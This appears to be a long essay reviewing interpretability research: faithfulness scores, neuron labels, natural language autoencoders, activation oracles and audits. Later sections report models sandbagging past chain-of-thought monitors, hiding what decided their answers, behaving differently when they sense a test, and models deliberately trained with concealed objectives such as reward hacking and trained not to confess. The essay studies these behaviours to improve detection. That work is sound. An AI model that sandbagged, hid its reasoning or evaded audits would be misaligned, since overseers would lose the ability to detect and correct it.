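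They also designed easier tests that compare a circuit with 100 random circuits from the same model. At their settings, a circuit passes if it is more faithful than at least 96 of them. The indirect-object circuit passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections, so it is far from an arbitrary selection, even though it isn't ideal. But a random circuit can fail because it lacks one vital connection, and beating random circuits does not rule out another circuit that is just as good. In the two-pathway network, for example, {B} is just as good as {A}.

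A faithfulness score is also an average over a limited number of trials, and most researchers report it without a margin of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposed a way to supply one in July 2026. The evaluator first declares which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and how often each should count. If each trial gives a score between 0 and 1, and the evaluator fixes the number of trials *n* in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average lies within this margin of the measured one:

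margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 1,000 trials and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043. This margin no longer holds if the evaluator keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, so Asiaee also gives margins that remain valid however often someone checks. The simplest replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), which widens the margin at 1,000 trials to 0.095. A more elaborate one that accounts for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in Asiaee's experiments.

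Evaluators can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to cause failures, as long as they reweight the results. For example, if they try an intervention twice as often as they declared, they give each of its results half the weight.

In tests on circuits for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, Asiaee found that some apparent differences between methods were too small to support a ranking. The results also depended on the declared interventions. Swapping a tenth of an explanation's variables is a much milder test than swapping half of them, so a score means little unless the fraction swapped is known. A narrow margin also does not show that an explanation is unique. If the declared trials were all ordinary runs of the two-pathway network, {A}, {B} and {A, B} would each score perfectly with the same small margin.

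### One true algorithm or a useful account

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that several circuits can explain the same behaviour. Realists hold that a trained network carries out one particular algorithm and that interpretability researchers should find it. Pragmatists accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, even if several do.

A realist faced with several explanations could choose between them as scientists often do, by preferring ones that are simple and have other virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind. This method works poorly on the two-pathway network, because simplicity either leaves a tie or favours a circuit that omits half the mechanism. The network is less of a problem for realism itself, since both pathways exist and the right interventions reveal them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours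 pragmatism but similarly argues that someone who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, and that realists therefore have the most reason to worry about ties.

Pragmatists can point to physicists, who use whichever formulation of classical mechanics is more convenient. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* mentions two, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in terms of different quantities and predict the same results. But those two make the same predictions about every possible experiment, whereas {A} and {A, B} do so only until someone intervenes on B. If a developer deletes A to remove an unwanted behaviour, believing that {A} produces it, the behaviour will continue through B. A pragmatist should therefore reject {A} too, if the explanation is meant to guide repairs.

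An incomplete explanation can still be useful. The circuit for indirect objects fails the strict tests, but it led Wang and colleagues to suspect that the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name. When they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well, such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

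*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a compromise in which people choose the questions an explanation should answer, but which explanations answer them best is then a matter of fact. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. For the XOR network, that would mean tens of thousands of interpretations, too many for anyone to use. It might be more practical to report only what the tied circuits have in common. Méloux and colleagues think that circuits found in different searches may sometimes share a stable core, even though their other connections vary. Reporting only the common part would not help with the two-pathway network, where {A} and {B} share no components.

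## Explanations written by language models

Finding a circuit takes many experiments and produces a diagram that few people can read, whereas a language model can write an explanation in ordinary sentences within seconds. Researchers have used language models to label neurons, describe whole lists of activations, and explain the models' own answers. To tell good explanations from bad ones, researchers need a way to score them, but explanations can score well on the usual measures for reasons other than being true.

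### Automated neuron labels

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the naming of neurons in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). Their procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads short texts with the neuron's activation written beside each token, and writes a label.
2. GPT-4 then gets only the label and another text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
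3. The computer calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the label's score. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Because a label can fail this test, a tested label is better than one nobody has checked, but a wrong label can also score well. Suppose a neuron responds to French cities and is active on ten of a text's 1,000 tokens, eight times for "Paris" and twice for "Lyon". The label "Paris" predicts eight of the ten activations and no false ones, which gives a correlation of 0.89. If the text mentions no cities outside France, the label "cities" scores a perfect 1. Šekrst and Geld note that Bills and colleagues acknowledged this limitation: their score cannot distinguish what a neuron responds to from something that merely occurs alongside it.

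Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) therefore tested the labels more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They took a label as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others. For a neuron that is active on "Lyon" but not on "London", the label "cities" gives a false positive on "London", and the label "Paris" gives a false negative on "Lyon". They also intervened on the neurons to test whether these affected how the model used the concept. Even the highest-scoring labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or none of the causal effect the labels implied. The lack of causal effect is weaker evidence against the labels, because a neuron may do what its label describes while many others do the same job.

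Later scoring methods address some of these problems. Korznikov and colleagues test whether a label can be used to pick out the activating texts from a mixed set, which can penalise labels that are too broad. Tigges and colleagues replace the neuron's activations with ones simulated from the description. This test is better because it measures how much of the information the network uses from the neuron is in the description.

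### How a natural language autoencoder works

A neuron label has to cover many texts. An activation verbalizer is a language model that describes all the activations at one point in one text. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to train one without knowing the right descriptions. They worked mainly at Anthropic, on its Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it has English text in the middle instead of a list of active dictionary entries:

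1. The model under study, called the target, processes a text. Researchers record its activations *h* at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target, gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers substitute a rescaled *h* for the numbers that normally represent that token. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
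3. The reconstructor, another copy of the target that stops at the layer *h* came from, reads only this text and outputs a new list of numbers, ĥ.
4. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer ĥ is to *h*. In essence,

reward = −|h − ĥ|²

Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that earn a high reward, while ordinary gradient descent trains the reconstructor to reduce the same error.

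Nothing in this reward requires the text to be true, or even readable. The two copies could learn a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the text did turn into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. The researchers took two precautions. Before reinforcement learning, they had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Then, during reinforcement learning, they subtracted a penalty from the reward that grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from their values at the end of this supervised training. The penalty keeps the style close to that of the summaries.

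The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the supervised start and 60–80% by the end of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations for a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. Each change lowered the variance explained only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

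### Rhymes, rewards and unexpected Russian

The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

To test this, they edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original's result from the edited version's, and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. When they made the change strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activations with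 the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, in a layer that earlier research had linked to planning.

Adding a direction built from a text about mice might make any model more likely to write "mouse", whether or not it had planned to write "rabbit". A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number, but it always gave an odd one without the formula. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of a token at the end of the formula and made a corresponding change to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a change in a random direction. The edit did not mention odd numbers as the desired answer,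 so it cannot have worked just by making a word more likely. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

In the most practical success, the NLA's explanations helped researchers find flawed training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. One user had mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers began to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English and left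 the answers in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

This is good evidence that NLAs can suggest useful hypotheses. The researchers confirmed this one by looking at the data, so their conclusion did not require anything the verbalizer wrote to be true.

### False statements

Many of those sentences are false. In the rhyme experiment, the explanation quoted a line about "Wearing my white jacket" that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to extract the explanations' claims about the input and check them against the text. They describe the rate of false claims as substantial. It stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

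Broad claims were more reliable than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation might identify the subject correctly but name a chronicle the passage never mentions. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, therefore recommends reading explanations for their themes and confirming findings in other ways.

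The reconstructor is not much help in finding the false claims. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a finer test that changes one claim to say something false and leaves everything else alone:

grounding of a claim = reconstruction quality with the claim − quality with the claim reversed

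An audit of 1,517 claims by an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B found that the reconstruction could depend on a claim's wording even when the claim was false. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle may still help the reconstructor, because it indicates that the passage is about Korean history.

More training may not solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended NLAs to use activations from several layers and tokens, and found ways to reduce false claims. They also tested whether NLAs could reveal knowledge a model had not stated, or show that a hint had misled it. Every score improved early in training, but some fell as training continued.

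### Identifying a state without describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that the underlying problem behind false claims is that the reconstructor needs only enough information to produce the right activations. They imagine an explanation with two parts. The first says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part already identifies the activations, the second adds nothing to the reconstruction. Deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false account of what the state does, would then lower the score little or not at all.

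*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that people will understand the verbalizer's text correctly. Suppose someone swaps the words "rewarded" and "penalized" in everything the verbalizer writes, and swaps them back before the reconstructor reads it. The reconstructions are exactly as good as before, but every human reader now gets the opposite meaning.

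The proof doesn't show that real NLAs use words in such a perverse way, and the supervised start and the penalty make it unlikely. An experiment by Zhang and Turner, reported by Denamganaï, is more worrying. They gave two NLAs a supervised start, one on ordinary explanations and the other on implausible ones. After full training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%. A language model judged 7.6% of the first one's claims plausible, and 0.7% of the second's. The two NLAs therefore described the same model very differently but reconstructed its activations almost equally well. Much of the explanations' content seems to come from the summaries used at the start.

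Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' interventions are the best reply to this objection. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanation changed the reconstruction, and the resulting direction changed the model's answers sensibly. Words about what a state does can therefore affect the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the evidence about the state's role came from changing the model and observing its answers. The reconstruction score would have been just as high for a false description that led the reconstructor to the same activations.

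They are right about the score, but that doesn't mean the explanations are unsupported, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an intervention that could have failed. It is less clear what the intervention tested, because the direction came from the reconstructor and might have had the same effect if a person had written both versions of the text without the verbalizer. Repeating the experiment with invented explanations would help to settle this. If they steered the model equally well, the original result would be evidence that the reconstructor can interpret English text, but little evidence that the verbalizer had described the original activations correctly.

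The objection is strongest where researchers most want to use NLAs. Developers test models in staged scenarios, and a model may behave better if its activations represent the scenario as a test. NLA explanations referred to being tested on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and on less than 1% of the ordinary Claude conversations examined. There are no known right answers to compare these explanations with, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, and it rose or fell when they added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested.

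These checks show that the explanations track some real difference between tests and normal use. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would also pass them. Showing that the model believes it is being tested requires further evidence, such as a comparison of tests and ordinary requests with identical formatting. The measure can also miss awareness of testing. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure detected this awareness less often than the model mentioned it in its own writing, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

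### Can a reader do as well with the text alone?

An activation verbalizer is useful only if it reveals something people could not learn by reading the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of a model, with no additional training, and prompts the copy to describe it. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) first trains the copy to answer questions about activations.

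Researchers had evaluated both methods with factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to the same models along with the original text, but without the activations. These are the average shares of correct answers:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

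Neither method did better on average than a model that had no access to the activations, so correct answers to these questions don't show that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the input. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the original text from the activations, and answering from the recovered text worked about as well as LIT on most of the questions. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the input text and answering from its own knowledge.

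To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, the researchers trained target models on biographies of imaginary people but did not train the verbalizers on them. In one version, the facts matched what a person's name suggests, such as a likely country of origin. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new target on them, accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalizers' answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so the verbalizers were apparently guessing from the names. In a third version, both the people and the facts were pure fantasy, and neither method got any answers right.

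A reversed experiment taught the fantasy facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful verbalizer should have found nothing to report, but LIT got 12–45% of the answers right, depending on the question. The lower scores could be due to chance, since each question had at most ten possible answers. The higher ones are hard to explain unless the verbalizer was using its own knowledge.

These experiments did not include NLAs, whose verbalizers get no question that might suggest an answer. Denamganaï tested the NLAs released for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on about 95 conversations each. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of some aspect of it, then up to eight false versions that changed one or two details. Another model read the NLA's explanation and tried to pick the true account. Its score was the share of false accounts that it ranked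 below the true one. Since some false accounts are easy to spot without any evidence, Denamganaï also measured the score with an explanation from the wrong conversation, and calculated

gain = (score − score with the wrong explanation) / (1 − score with the wrong explanation)

For Qwen, the scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. A model that read the conversation itself gained between 92% and 100%. The explanations were much better for telling which of several conversations an account came from. Šekrst and Geld's argument would predict this pattern, in which the text identifies the activations but gets the details wrong. But some of the details may have been missing from the activations, because each explanation covered only one token near the end of the conversation. A linear probe on Qwen's activations gained only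 17%.

A second experiment concerned whether a hint had changed a model's answer, which the conversation alone does not show. The models answered multiple-choice questions, some with a hint such as a professor's opinion. Denamganaï also ran each question without the hint to see whether the hint had changed the answer or pointed to the one the model already gave. A probe on the activations just before the answer could partly tell these cases apart. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 72–73% of the time for Qwen and 76–87% for Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. Yet none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Explanations of other tokens might have done so, but at this token the NLAs left out an influence that was detectable in the activations and had changed some of the answers.

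### Activation oracles and their confidence

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, like LIT but trained on a wider range of tasks. A good way to test an oracle is to ask it for something that isn't in the text. Researchers train a target model to hint at a secret word without ever writing it, then ask the oracle for the word. The oracle receives only the activations, so it cannot copy the answer from the input.

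Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used this task to find out whether people can tell when an oracle is right. They tested four oracles with 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and three ways of asking the question, which makes 6,000 trials for each. They compared several measures of confidence, including these three:

- The oracle answers, then writes a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence.
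- The researchers ask the same question 20 times with some randomness, and use the share of answers that agree.
- They give the oracle the list of 20 possible words and use the probability it assigns to its top choice.

The table gives the range across the four oracles. "Separation" is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. "Calibration error" is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if an oracle is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, the gap for those answers is 0.2.

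| Measure of confidence | Right answers | Separation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Choice from a list | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement among repeated answers was a much better guide to whether an answer was right. In one example, an oracle wrote 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer, but the repeated answers agreed 75% of the time for the right one and 10% for the wrong one.

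The oracles did best when given a list of possible answers. When they answered freely and got it wrong, they usually wrote a generic word such as "secret", or nothing. The list rules out such answers, and with it the oracles chose the right word in a third to a half of these cases. An oracle can therefore extract more from the activations than its written answer suggests. But someone looking for a model's unknown goals has no list to offer. Torrielli and colleagues recommend checking whether repeated answers agree, though this won't detect an error that the oracle makes every time.

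An oracle can also learn to miss what it should find. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of the open model Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". In the condition with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the activations of the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word named it 71% of the time. Those trained on a model hiding the same word named it only 35% of the time, though one might expect their training to help.

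A probe could still detect the hidden word in the oracle's own activations, and undoing the oracle's training in a few middle layers made the word more likely to appear in its answers. An oracle trained on the "leaf" model could still find "moon" in a model that was hiding both words. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learns to ignore any trace that a word leaves in every training example, because that trace does not help it choose between answers.

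The effect was smaller in models trained to refuse all questions about the secret, and the study covers only five words and one base model. The effect still matters for NLAs because researchers often train a verbalizer on activations from the model they want to inspect. Such training doesn't always create a blind spot. In one of Anthropic's auditing exercises, an NLA that started as a copy of the audited model did mention that model's hidden motive. But a model may represent something even if an oracle or a verbalizer fails to mention it.

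### Models' accounts of their own reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Šekrst and Geld review 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues and by Lanham and colleagues, which found that these steps can omit what determined the answer. When a prompt contained a misleading hint, models often followed it without mentioning it. When researchers cut the written steps short or inserted errors, the answer often stayed the same. Denamganaï cites more recent measurements. When models succeeded in deliberately doing badly on a test, monitors reading their chains of thought missed it in 16–36% of cases. Models told to hide a factor that decided their answer mostly left it out, which is harder to notice than a coded message. Anwar and colleagues found that further training can make chains of thought more informative to a monitor.

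## Tests in which the right answer is known

Someone who reads a chain of thought usually can't tell what it leaves out, because nobody knows everything that influenced the model's answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by introducing an influence they know about, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they trained a classifier to rely on snow.

The general procedure is:

1. Build or train a network with a particular mechanism or fault, and check that it really has it.
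2. Give the network, with an explanation, to someone who doesn't know what to look for.
3. Count how often they find it.

A good test includes networks without the planted fault as well as networks with it, to count false alarms. Otherwise, someone who accused every X-ray classifier of relying on a hospital tag would be right every time. A good test also includes people who get no explanation, to show whether the explanation made any difference. Many experiments leave out one of these controls.

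### Data scientists and faulty data

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 machine learning practitioners use standard tools on data with planted problems. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. The model therefore treated being 38 as a sign of a high income, and the tool's graph of age against income had a spike at 38.

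Five participants used SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. Its graphs plot those curves, so they show exactly what the model computes.

| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty mistakes are too few to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages replaced by 38 | 4 of 11 |
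| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Three names for the same kind of employer | 1 of 11 |

The average participant noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. This average overstates how much the tools helped, because most people noticed that the data were old after the researchers had asked them outright whether the model would work on current data. Participants had 44 chances to notice the four faults planted in the data, and did so 11 times.

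They were still confident, rating their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. One of them saw the spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The graph faithfully and clearly showed the model's fault, but this person took it as a reason to believe the model.

Everyone in the study used a tool, so it can't show whether the tools helped or did harm. In a narrower survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw explanations in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable. But they were just as confident in the explanations, barely more likely to voice suspicion, and thought the model just as ready for use.

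### When people can see the whole model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran larger experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that multiplied each property of a flat by a weight and added the results. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model used two properties in some versions and eight in others. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, so any difference between the groups' estimates must have come from how the researchers presented the model.

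The model's weights revealed that it wrongly added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms a flat had. The researchers invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights corrected this price less than those who did not, the opposite of what should happen if seeing the weights helps people catch mistakes. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the national average, had the same result.

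Two further experiments suggest that people who saw the weights did worse because they were busy with them and failed to notice that a flat was unusual. When people estimated every price before seeing the model, those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. And when the researchers added a note pointing out that a flat was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

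The weights were a completely faithful explanation, because they were the model. Seeing them did help with one task, since people who saw the weights of the two-property model were best at predicting its output. The harm is less certain to carry over to other settings, because the clearest evidence for it comes from a single invented flat, and someone with expertise, such as an estate agent, might have noticed immediately that it had three bathrooms.

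### Cues that nobody has mentioned

Kaur and colleagues asked a question about each planted fault, such as how age related to income. In real use, nobody knows which question to ask. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022).

One of their networks estimated the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Before training, the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto every X-ray in the pre-puberty category, so the network could recognise that category without using the bones. In other versions the cue was stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned to use the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other categories and counted how many switched category. They called a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than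 10% did for every cue and category.

They then compared attribution maps from the two kinds of network, using a standard measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for the hospital tag. The middle column covers plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the image.

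| What they compared | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal and faulty networks' maps of the same tagged image | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |
| Normal and faulty networks' maps of the same image without a tag | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

When the image contained the tag, the faulty network's maps marked it, and guided backpropagation marked it best. The normal network ignored the tag, but its maps of tagged images looked fairly similar, so a reader could easily have concluded that it relied on the tag too. Guided backpropagation was the most misleading method, as one might expect, since its maps hardly changed when researchers randomised the weights.

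When an image had no tag, a map had nothing to mark. The three gradient methods gave noticeably different maps for the two networks, but a reader has only one network and can't make that comparison. Two normal networks with different random starts might also produce different maps. The blurred background was harder to detect than the tag, and all the methods did poorly on it even when the researchers knew it was there.

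Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. Only some participants knew which false cues the classifier might be using. Besides SmoothGrad, the researchers tried a list of the most influential training images and TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names.

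Among people who had not heard about the cues, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. So the explanations made people more doubtful, but the median fell only to the middle of the scale. The list of training images also lowered the median for normal classifiers to 3, so it may just have made people more doubtful of classifiers in general. The only group whose median fell to 2 knew about the cues and used TCAV, which lets people test for a cue directly.

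*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a measure for comparing any kinds of explanation when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective. The two papers agree on less than their similar titles suggest, but both depend on having networks with and without the fault, and a hospital that buys one classifier has no sound copy to compare it with.

### Explanations of discriminatory models

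A discriminatory model is a convenient planted fault, because most people know what discrimination is without instruction. In a series of studies, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*) gave 818 people without expertise in machine learning explanations of models that decided on loans. They tested how well people understood each explanation, for example by asking which input mattered most. People who understood the biased models better were more likely to notice the bias, and people who noticed it trusted the models less.

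That is how a good explanation should work. The researchers then varied the graphs' design to find out whether it was responsible. Graphs that stated the inputs' effects explicitly made people better at detecting bias, but only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A design that made the bias harder to notice increased trust by a similar amount, though the model was just as biased.

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, set out to mislead people using only accurate information. Their model predicted that every Black man who graduated from law school would fail the bar exam and that every other graduate would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time because most candidates pass, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right more often, 94.8% of the time.

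The 83 participants each judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw little more than the candidate's profile and the prediction. A second group also saw accuracy figures. A third saw all of this and more, including graphs comparing the candidate with others and short profiles of three similar candidates. The researchers showed the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions, because the predictions would have revealed too much.

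The people who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the people who saw the least did. Nobody worked out what the model was doing, but 12 of the 28 people who saw the least mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, as did smaller shares of the other groups.

This is a small study of an extreme case, and the differences between the groups on three of its four fairness questions could be due to chance. Still, it fits with the larger study. Kaufman and colleagues' clearer graphs showed people which inputs had affected the decision and Correll and colleagues' extra graphs did not, but a test that only checked each item for accuracy would have passed both.

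### Networks with known circuits

The results of these experiments depend on the participants as well as the explanations. Researchers can test a method for finding circuits without human participants by comparing its output with a circuit they already know, much as they tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations.

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that converts a short program directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network used for language models, without any training. The program might, for instance, calculate what share of the letters so far are "x". Because the compiler assigns each step to a particular component, the researcher knows the whole circuit and can count the parts that a method misses and the parts that it wrongly includes.

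But compiled weights don't look much like learned ones. The language used to write the programs is also too limited for most of what language models do, and the paper acknowledges that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

*InterpBench* (2024) contains 86 small transformers, many of them based on Tracr's programs. They are trained, which makes them more like real networks. The training method swaps activations between runs and rewards the network for giving the answer that the program would give after the same swap. It also penalises components outside the intended circuit if they affect the output. An earlier version without that penalty failed to produce the intended circuits. If researchers hadn't checked the networks, they would have marked methods wrong for failing to find circuits that weren't there.

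ACDC tests connections one at a time and drops those that make little difference. On the benchmark, it was much better at finding the true circuits than methods that learn which parts to keep, but statistically indistinguishable from a version of attribution patching, one of the faster methods based on gradients.

InterpBench describes its benchmark as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that fails on these tiny networks will not give faithful results on the largest language models. That seems likely, but success is harder to interpret, because each network has one circuit for one task, and the training discourages anything outside that circuit from contributing to the output. The networks are therefore unlikely to contain backup heads like those in GPT-2's circuit for Mary and John, and backup heads make real circuits harder to find.

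### Searching a language model for a hidden behaviour

Researchers can also hide a behaviour in a full-sized language model and ask others to find it. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, four teams investigated a model with a concealed reward-hacking objective, meaning that it pursued high scores instead of what the scores were supposed to reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. This shows that an audit can succeed, but four teams are too few to rank the methods they used, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

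Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or inventing citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

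The agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation. In most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text outside the chat format, with a helper | 58.0% |
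| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words the agent chose, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Adding a direction for honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. None of the top three tools uses the model's internals. The tools that do, which included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, those trained on documents and with the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points.

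Part of the advantage of plain questioning comes from how the researchers planted the behaviours. A model trained on documents about its own secret may produce a similar document when asked to continue a plain text. Continuing text with a helper succeeded on 86.6% of attempts with the easiest models. On models trained on conversations, the gains were much smaller, and with the stronger training against confession no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A model that picked up a tendency by accident would probably not have been trained on documents describing it.

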